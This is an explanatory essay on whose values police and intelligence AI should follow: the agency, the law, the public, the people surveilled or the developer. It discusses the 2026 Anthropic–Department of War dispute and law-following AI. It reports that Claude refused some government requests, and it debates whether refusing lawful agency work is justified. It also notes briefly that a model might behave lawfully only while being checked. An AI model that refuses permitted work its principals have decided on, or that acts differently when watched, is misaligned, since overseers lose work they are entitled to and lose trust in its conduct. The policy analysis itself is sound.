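# Alignment targets for AI deployed by police and security agencies

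## What an alignment target is and whose values could fill it

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on the goals that people intend for them. An alignment target is the set of instructions, rules or interests that people build a system to act on. Hardly anyone argues over a satnav's target, because the driver picks the destination and bears most of the consequences. Police forces and intelligence services use AI to forecast where crime will occur, compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people, or search records at an officer's request. Unlike the driver, the people these systems affect most, such as suspects and passers-by, give them no instructions.

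Such a system could be aligned to at least five targets: the wishes of the agency, the law, the views of the public, the interests of the people under surveillance, and the limits set by the company that built the model. These often agree; a search for a missing child, for example, would usually satisfy all five.

### The parties

Economists call someone who hands over a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies these terms to AI, where the system is the agent and its principal is the person or body whose instructions it should follow. For a police system, the principal is normally the force or the officer using it. The force is also the deployer, the body that puts the system to use. The developer is the company that builds and trains the model. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction but calls the developer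 a "provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). An affected party is someone the output affects but who gives the system no instructions, such as a man whose face resembles a suspect's, or a family on a street that the software marks as high-risk.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that every judgement of alignment refers to some principal, so a model can be well aligned relative to one and badly aligned relative to another. LaCroix separates the people who create, deploy, regulate or profit from a system from the people it affects, and expects the most consequential failures when these groups are different people. Policing comes close to that case, since officers seldom live on the streets their software sends them to patrol.

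Gabriel and Keeling, in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), split alignment into a technical problem (how to get values into a system) and a normative one (which values, and who picks them). They count four parties: the AI, its user, its developer and society. A system can go wrong by favouring any of these too much, for example by limiting the user's freedom for the sake of national security. These roles fit police work less neatly, because the user is the state and the person whose freedom is at stake belongs to society, along with everyone the police are protecting. Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge that society contains differing interests. This matters a great deal for surveillance, because a target that serves a shopkeeper who wants a march watched may fail the people marching, who are also members of the public.

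### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit's main distinction is between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals fit the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

Direct alignment can fail when the principal works out what they want, when they convey it to the system, or when the system turns it into actions. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer who wants hiring software free of racial bias deletes race from the data, but the software still picks up race from names, addresses and schools, so the operator doesn't get what he wanted. In the example of a social failure, a recommendation system keeps people on a social network as its operator intended, but political polarisation rises and he leaves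 the system running.

The difference between the two lies in externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor receive compensation. Korinek and Balwit's first example is surveillance. They think many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to be worth any benefit, but they do not want to eliminate every externality. Society might accept some tracking of individuals for its benefits, and the test is whether the balance of harms and benefits is the one society would choose.

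That test runs into an old problem about voting. Suppose three residents rank live facial recognition (A), more foot patrols (B) and more street cameras (C). One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet noticed such cycles in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, no rule for combining people's rankings avoids the problem except dictatorship. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a weaker standard. People may agree that A beats both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C, and a system counts as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings people generally agree on. Rights are one common way to write those rankings down. For policing, the drawback is that people disagree about much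 of surveillance, and the standard provides no guidance where they do.

Society has usually applied rules to a machine's operator and left the operator to control the machine, which works if the operator obeys the rules and the machine obeys the operator. Where either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit want rules that apply directly to the AI system. Law-following AI, which is designed to refuse actions that would break the law even when its principal orders them, is a version of that idea. They add that the old rules were written when surveillance was expensive, and that AI has removed much of that cost. When following someone took a team of officers, governments reserved it for high-value targets, and a law against following everyone was hardly needed.

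A police force might answer that this distinction hardly applies to it because it already acts for society. Korinek and Balwit allow that direct alignment would be enough if society itself ran the system and had a complete set of preferences. Much of the disagreement between people who would have the AI follow the agency and people who would not is about how close a real force comes to meeting those conditions. Even on the most favorable view of the police, the agency's proper purpose includes more than catching offenders. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2020), in *Algorithms and values in justice and security*, draw on the philosopher Seumas Miller's account, in which the purpose of police work is to protect moral rights within the law. They read this as including the rights of suspects.

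### Fair principles among people who disagree

People who disagree about values might still agree on fair terms for living with the disagreement. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022), written while Gabriel was a research scientist at DeepMind, takes this approach. It builds on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. Someone who might turn out to be a detective, a burglary victim or a teenager whom officers keep stopping has no reason to choose rules that favour any one of them.

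Rawls meant his principles for the major institutions of a society, not for every private choice. Gabriel argues that AI now falls under them when it shapes how those institutions work. His examples include police facial recognition and software that directs police resources. Such systems affect people's life chances, including their exposure to the coercive power of the state. Under these principles, whoever deploys the system must offer a public rationale that people with different moral beliefs could accept. Appealing to the private goals of an individual or an organisation is not enough. Developers and deployers should test the system beforehand and explain its performance in terms a layperson can follow. The rules must apply evenly to everyone. Gabriel also thinks that the basic liberties may now include protection against invasive surveillance.

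Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that the right alignment target is whatever principles a fair process produces. They reject "follow human intentions" and "be helpful, honest and harmless" because both are incomplete and neither adequately accounts for the need to justify a system to the people it affects.

One obvious objection is that people may never agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which defends a similar view, concedes this but argues that people can settle on norms far more easily than on a single ranking of all outcomes. Schuster and Kilov (2025) raise a more practical objection in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They find that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and training on a written set of principles all fail to give a model's morally controversial outputs political legitimacy, so the fair process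 still largely has to be built.

Gabriel's test is also better at ruling out reasons than at picking answers. "It would improve our arrest figures" fails because it looks like an organisation's private goal. "Fewer people would be burgled" and "people should be free to march without the police writing down their names" both pass, and the test alone is not enough to choose between them.

### What the software does

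Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Ensign and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, define the most common version as the task of deciding how to distribute patrol officers among a set of areas, given past crime records for those areas. Other versions score people. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which Hayes and colleagues discuss, named people at risk of gun violence.

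Face matching software measures facial features and calculates how similar two faces are. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to a possible match. Retrospective face search takes one image of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and returns the most similar faces in a database. *Police use of facial recognition* (UK government, 2025) also describes a phone app that officers can use to check the identity of someone in front of them.

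A language model produces text in response to text. Tim Cushing's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (Techdirt, 2026) describes a product that drafts officers' reports from body-camera audio. If engineers connect a language model to databases, it can also run searches and combine the results. It will attempt whatever task an analyst types, whereas a patrol forecaster does only the job chosen when the force bought it. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and reach more people, and a police language model is more general than any other system in this list.

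### Where values enter

An agency's values enter an AI system through a series of small decisions, some of which look purely technical, rather than through one explicit specification.

The earliest choice is which outcome the system predicts. A police force that wants less crime cannot train software on future crime, so it uses a proxy, usually arrests. LaCroix points out that arrests are a better measure of what police do than of what offenders do. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) describes another substitution. Violent crimes are too rare to give a model much to learn from, so it is tempting to add nuisance offences, but these probably just follow where people gather, in which case the force gets a map of busy places. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020) makes a broader point, following the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, that a force buying a predictive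 tool is also deciding what kind of policing its community should have.

The software learns from past examples, called training data. If officers spent years stopping people in one district, many of the records will come from that district. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that once people have chosen the outcome to predict, the data and the candidate predictors, the rest is mostly statistics, so those choices are the place to look for discrimination.

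A system that gives scores also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert or names a match. Some police live facial recognition uses 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also stops more innocent ones, so setting it means choosing whose interests give way. The UK government leaves that choice to the police, subject to their duty to treat people fairly. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the threshold for retrospective searches to reduce bias against women, Black people and the young, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads.

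Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. They may set out these refusals in a model specification, a written account of how a model should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which the company's hard rules come first and neither customers nor users can override them. Below these are defaults, which customers and users can change. The hard rules include prohibitions on helping to break the law or cause physical harm. A woman walking past a camera has no place in the chain of command because she issues no instructions, so she is protected only by any rules that cover people like her.

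The remaining decisions are made outside the model. A usage policy sets out what the developer allows customers to do with the model, which may be able to do things the policy forbids. A contract can tighten or loosen those terms for a particular agency. An "any lawful use" clause lets the agency use the model for anything the law allows, without further limits from the developer. Finally, somebody has to monitor the system after deployment. The AI Act defines this monitoring as providers collecting and reviewing experience from the use of their systems so they can correct faults. What gets corrected depends on what counts as a fault, so a police force that logs missed suspects but not needless stops will end up with a different system from one that logs both.

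The agency and its suppliers make most of these choices. Legislatures and courts can constrain them. The affected party makes none.

### The protest list

An invented case helps compare the five targets. A police analyst uses a language model connected to street cameras, number-plate readers and location data that the force bought from a commercial broker. Several thousand people have just held a lawful protest, and nobody has reported a crime. The analyst asks the model to list who attended and rank them by likelihood of offending.

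Parts of this already have real counterparts. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) relays a WIRED investigation into a tool that lets police search for people by their movements, without a number plate, a name or a crime to start from. *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network To Surveil Protesters* (Techdirt, 2025) draws on ten months of searches across the United States to show police using number-plate readers around protests. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports on a police document that shows officers scanning social media for posts against AI data centres.

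The request is vaguer than it looks. "Attended" could mean ten minutes within a hundred metres, which would take in the staff of every café on the route. "Offending" could mean a future arrest, a conviction, or a broken window at the next march, and the analyst has not said which. If nobody else decides, the model will. Before any of that, though, there is the matter of whether it should answer at all:

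- If it follows the agency, it produces the list and the ranking, provided the force's own rules allow an analyst to ask.
- If it follows the law, it carries out only the steps that statutes, warrants and court rulings in that jurisdiction permit, which may be all of them or none.
- If it follows the public, it does what people have agreed, through elected bodies or some other fair process, that police may do with such data.
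- If it protects the people surveilled, it refuses, because they have a strong interest in protesting unwatched and no one suspects them of anything.
- If it keeps to the developer's limits, it refuses when the company's rules forbid tracking protesters, even if the force wants the list and the law allows it.

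## The case for following the agency

Many people in government think an AI system used by a police or intelligence agency should follow that agency's wishes, with the law as the only limit and no further say for the company that built the model. Their arguments are based on accountability and reliability. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made both arguments in a dispute with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The dispute was over military contracts, but one of the two disputed uses was mass surveillance of Americans, and US intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024.

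### Accountability and reliability

The public gives particular bodies the power to carry out surveillance and make arrests, subject to conditions. A legislature decides what those bodies may do and how much they may spend. Judges can refuse a warrant or order a practice to stop, and elected leaders can sack the people in charge. Residents who dislike how their police use cameras can therefore complain to people with authority over the police, even if those complaints often fail. They have no such recourse against a software company, which answers to its owners and customers and may be in another country.

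On this view, a supplier that forbids something the law permits is overruling the legislature. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made this argument in a February 2026 post, writing that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Judge Rita Lin quotes the post in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The argument applies even to a company with good values, because the power that lets it block the tracking of protesters would also let another company block an investigation into its own investors, and voters can't remove either company.

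Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Department, makes a milder version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a supplier of essential software "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", because this leaves commanders unsure how they can use it.

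Uncertainty about whether a request is legitimate matters most in an emergency. Suppose someone has abducted a child, and a detective asks a model to trace a car through every number-plate reader in the county. The same request from a jealous husband would be alarming, and the model may have no way to tell the two apart or to check that a warrant exists. If it refuses, the detective loses time because of a decision engineers made months earlier, knowing nothing about the case. He may also have no other search tool if the force let its older ones lapse when it bought the new one.

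In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency. The CDC was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security customers. A company can reasonably refuse to answer some questions from the general public that a disease-control agency has good reason to ask. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution. Even so, a public agency with a lawful purpose had to wait for a private company to resolve the problem.

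### The dispute over Claude

The Department had worked under Anthropic's limits for some time before it objected to them. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its policy for the public. The Department's policy allowed uses such as the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. While those two restrictions were in place, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

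That autumn, in talks about a new deployment, the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" wording in every Department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two restrictions by email. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law was not written to address. The company also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department, worried about delay. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception.

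Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

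Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him they were "very close". The next day the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

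The clause is narrower than the argument about it suggests. It removes the supplier's contractual limits, so the agency's own lawyers decide first what the law allows, but it does not change the model. A model trained to refuse certain requests will go on refusing them until the developer supplies a different one. Adding contractual limits does not change the model either. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Department was using Claude.

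### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and granted Anthropic summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic under the other statute on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

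| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the statute | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
| Did Anthropic's conduct qualify? | No. The statute covers hidden sabotage, and Anthropic had bargained openly | Yes. The Department had "ample support" for finding a risk |
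| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No. It had no chance to respond before the government acted | Yes. The Department notified it promptly and then let it contest the decision |

The disagreement is partly about the wording of the statutes, and lawyers dispute whether the appeals court correctly read the one before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's dissent also depended on the definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law&Crime reported that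 she said at the May hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part.

The reliability argument depends heavily on what a supplier can do to a model after the customer has it. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that the government did not rebut. A model on the Department's systems is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the Department's prompts. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before approving it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

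In response, the government dropped the claim about live interference and argued that a future version of Claude might have hidden flaws. Lin was not persuaded, because the Department decides when to install a new version. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The appeals court majority put the risk at an earlier stage, when the model is trained. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Katsas also described how the company trains Claude on a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said this training makes Claude follow principles that include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Claude might therefore refuse a surveillance unit's lawful request even if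 no contract forbids it.

These findings are compatible, because a company can be unable to interfere with a model after delivery and still have determined beforehand much of what the model will refuse. Lin's findings concern models on the Department's own systems, so most police forces should be careful about being reassured by them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, so a force that buys an ordinary subscription is closer to the CDC's position than to the Department's.

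The judges also differed over what seems to be the same episode. The D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, and said the dispute left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a comment to another software supplier. The Department identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop it, and before the government took any of its measures, Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection.

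An agency could reasonably worry that, under either version, it wouldn't know what the tool would do. It could have this worry without objecting to every refusal. A force can plan around software that never does two things if both are clearly defined and known to everyone, but not around an exception that depends on reaching someone at the company. "Mass surveillance" is also a loose term. A detective who requests the location records of every phone near a murder scene might reasonably wonder whether it covers his request.

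Opacity is a weaker ground for agency control. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority in Washington, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions would also fit any competitor's model. Signing an "any lawful use" clause does not make a supplier's model easier to inspect, and a supplier that intended sabotage would presumably sign it too.

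Both courts accept the basic claim of the agency's case, that an agency need not buy a model whose limits it dislikes. Lin wrote that the Department is free to select its own AI supplier, and her order does not require it to use Claude. She held that the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the designation under the statute before her were unlawful. The court in Washington left the designation under the other statute in place, so the Department can still keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

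A city police department choosing software for its detectives may struggle to claim the same deference, because it is not fighting a war. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a company's financial losses against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict, MeriTalk reported.

The result in Washington may also change. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not agreed to do so by 20 November, but Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would. Morse points to three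 major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

### What the courts left open about surveillance

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or what would count as mass surveillance. Anthropic's claims concerned retaliation, fair procedure and the limits of two procurement statutes. Lin held that the company had a right to argue publicly for its restrictions, but did not hold that the restrictions were right. The majority in Washington held that the Department could exclude a supplier for refusing an essential term, and that ruling did not require it to decide whether the term was wise.

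The Department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two restrictions would have limited it little in practice, and it objected mainly to a supplier setting them. That position is coherent, but it leaves Americans protected only by the Department's present intentions and existing surveillance law. If Amodei is right that legislators wrote that law before anyone could analyse location data on the scale now possible, "any lawful use" permits a good deal that no legislature considered.

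The word "lawful" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. During the California case, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. An analyst works from the agency's reading of the law, and a court may not correct that reading for years, if anyone brings a case.

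### When the agency breaks the law

The main objection to agency control is that accountability can fail. A president or a mayor can turn a security service against opponents, and officers can break the law on their own initiative. Large surveillance operations used to need many staff, any of whom could refuse, stall or call a journalist. This was sometimes a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. Identifying several thousand protesters by hand, for example, would take a roomful of analysts several days, and one of them might well ask what crime they were investigating. With an obedient model, one analyst can do the work in an afternoon.

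The Anthropic dispute provides some evidence against both sides. Lin found that the measures against the company violated the First and Fifth Amendments, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to order every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. The appeals court rejected similar constitutional claims about the designation it reviewed, so the judges disagree on how far the government broke the law. Federal agencies began to comply with the president's order the day he issued it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude "effective immediately", and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". This supports the fear that agencies will carry out unlawful orders. It also suggests that officials refuse such orders less often than the objection implies, since Lin mentions no refusals in describing the agencies'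 response.

Defenders of agency control would answer that courts are the remedy for a lawless agency, and that a court granted Anthropic an injunction within a month of the president's post. They could add that moving the power of refusal to a supplier does not make that power safe, because a government can press the supplier hard, as the Department did, or use another one. Hegseth told Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors. Law-following AI would also sometimes refuse the detective looking for the abducted child because it couldn't see his warrant.

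This reply is strong for public disputes. Anthropic learned within minutes that the government had acted against it, because the president announced it on social media, and it could afford to sue in two courts at once. People on a secret list of protesters usually don't know the list exists, so they have no evidence to bring to a judge, and voters can't punish a practice they have never heard of. Accountability is therefore weakest in covert surveillance, where cheap and obedient software also adds most to what an agency can do.

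An agency could fix much of this without giving its supplier a veto. It could require a second officer's approval for any search that doesn't start from a reported crime, require a warrant number before the system opens location records, and send its logs to an inspector outside the chain of command. These rules would bring back some of the people whom automation removed and leave decisions with public officials. However, an "any lawful use" clause doesn't require such rules, and an agency that meant to misuse the system would be the least likely to adopt them voluntarily, so a legislature would probably have to impose them.

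These checks would barely weaken the reliability argument. In the abduction case, a second officer can approve the search in a minute or two, and the law can allow officers to get a warrant afterwards. In the case of the protest list, nobody has reported a crime, so a judge has time to review the request first.

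## The case for following the law

Requiring a warrant number or a second officer's approval does little good if the software will run the search without them. A law-following AI model would itself refuse such a search. The agency would still choose the task, but the law would set limits that neither the agency nor the developer could waive.

### Law-following AI and legal alignment

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for designing AI to follow the law. It discusses AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves their principal and the risk looks worth taking. A henchman working for a police force would run an illegal search if nobody was ever going to find out, but would avoid the same search if a defence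 lawyer was likely to uncover it, because a judge might throw out the evidence.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Language models can read statutes directly and look up recent cases, so O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow the law in general, including laws passed after the agents are released. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field, which they call legal alignment and which also includes using judges' methods to interpret vague instructions. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts using public information, and the model has been told only to "respect privacy". A legally aligned model would consider how similar cases were decided and what the instruction was meant to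 achieve.

The main argument for having AI follow the law is legitimacy. Developers are a small and unrepresentative group, and users resent it when a company's values override a lawful request. Elected legislatures write statutes and courts settle disputes over their meaning, but nobody has the authority to settle disputes about ethics. Following the law also partly answers Hegseth's complaint about unelected tech executives, since a model that refused to track protesters because a statute forbade it would be carrying out the legislature's decision. However, the developer would still have to train the model to interpret the statute, and two companies could train in different interpretations.

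### Why government is the strongest case

O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when private users should have to use law-following AI, but they are confident that it should be required for sensitive government work. A government acts through people, and the law constrains it largely by constraining them. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have some right to refuse them. Officials who violate someone's rights can face prosecution or a lawsuit. Convicted felons generally can't join the FBI or get a security clearance. A model has no career or liberty to lose, so most of these controls would stop working if models replaced officials.

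In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Today the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the statute wouldn't apply, because it covers only a "person", and in some states the state would also be immune, leaving the prisoner with no one to sue.

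The argument holds even if open refusal is rare, as the agencies' response to the order against Claude suggests, because a timid official may still hesitate if he could go to prison. Lawsuits worry him less, because immunity blocks many claims and his employer usually pays the rest. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) reports that few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human ones. The proposal would therefore require agencies to show that a model obeys the law before they deploy it. That may be hard to show convincingly, because *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns that a model might learn to behave lawfully only while someone is checking.

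A government could instead keep AI agents out of sensitive jobs altogether. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt such a ban would last, because the public would lose real benefits and foreign rivals would adopt the technology anyway. The argument about rivals is much weaker for a county sheriff than for an intelligence service.

### Turning the law into an instruction

Before a model can "follow the law", somebody has to decide which laws count and from which jurisdictions, how to interpret them, and how sure the model must be that a request is illegal before it refuses.

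O'Keefe and colleagues care most about constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, and much less about jaywalking laws. That list leaves out much of the law on surveillance. The rules on what police may do with a database are often in data-protection regulations, retention schedules and city ordinances, which few people would call foundational.

Kolt and colleagues list several jurisdictions whose law could govern an AI, including those where the servers, the developer, the user and the affected people are. Choosing among them is easier for police than for most users, because a police force normally answers to the law of its own territory. Shared number-plate networks complicate the choice, because an officer in one state may be able to search cameras in another, where the same search is illegal.

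Judges disagree about how to interpret statutes, and a model that follows the law would have to use one approach or another. Textualists go by the plain meaning of a statute's words, and purposivists by what the legislature was trying to achieve. Hernandez Delgado sees problems with both approaches. A model that follows the letter of the law will look for the nearest course of action the wording doesn't prohibit, while one that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for. That takes moral and social judgement, which brings back the disputed values that law was supposed to replace. Kolt and colleagues would answer that judges have long handled this with precedent and accepted rules of interpretation. That is a fair answer for judges, who publish their reasons and can be overturned on appeal, but it works for a police model only if someone outside the force can also read the model's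 reasons and correct it.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent unsure whether an action is legal might act on its best prediction of what a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out anything that could change the verdict without changing the law, such as a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. They don't want perfect obedience to every law. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would never break the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. Police work has many similar cases, and a model that refused whenever it doubted an action's legality would be of little use to a detective.

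### Buying what police would need a warrant to demand

Law often lags behind technology, as the police use of location data shows. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police used a warrant to ask Google which phones had been nearby, and Google eventually identified three users. One of them, Okello Chatrie, had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. A person has "a reasonable expectation of privacy in records about his cell phone's location", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

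The earlier ruling in *Carpenter* (2018) required a warrant for a week or more of phone tracking and left open whether shorter tracking needs one. *Chatrie* covers tracking of any length, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*. The law firm ZwillGen reads *Chatrie* as requiring a warrant whenever the government compels a company to hand over a phone's location, so a subpoena is no longer enough.

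However, agencies can also buy location data. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* names the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the Internal Revenue Service among the other buyers. The records come from the advertising industry. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* points out that buying them gives agencies the equivalent of the search in *Chatrie* without a warrant. The usual legal defence is that police may buy whatever the public can buy. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article from before *Chatrie*, found that the purchases broke no existing statute and that no court had ruled on whether they were constitutional.

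Tokson (2024) disputes the premise that this data is on public sale. Brokers sell sensitive phone data either to law enforcement alone or to marketing companies in large anonymised batches, so an ordinary person can't buy a neighbour's movements, and the data remains private in practice. *Chatrie* supports this argument, because the Court placed the privacy interest in the records themselves, and it is hard to see why paying for them would remove it. But the holding is about police who "demand" information, so whether it extends to purchases is still open.

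Congress could close the gap but has not. A bipartisan group proposed requiring a warrant for such purchases during the 2026 fight over Section 702, a foreign surveillance law. No bill with that requirement passed, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*. The public doesn't have a full account of the purchases. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to make agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it.

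A law-following model would therefore have to guess. Suppose it estimates a 40 per cent chance that a court would require a warrant for purchased records. It would run the search if its designers had told it to refuse only what is probably illegal, but not if they had told it to refuse anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being illegal. Whoever sets that threshold decides, for now, whether police can track phones without a judge's approval. Kolt and colleagues point out that when the law changes, the target of a model aligned to law changes with it. That is an advantage over a fixed list of company rules, but it doesn't help people whose records the police search in the meantime.

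### Secret and disputed opinions

A government can also keep its interpretation of the law secret. From 2006 a US surveillance court interpreted a statute on business records as allowing the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public found out in 2013 through Edward Snowden's leaks, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute did not authorise the programme. A model relying on the public text might have refused to take part, but with access to the secret rulings it would have found that a judge had approved the collection and gone ahead.

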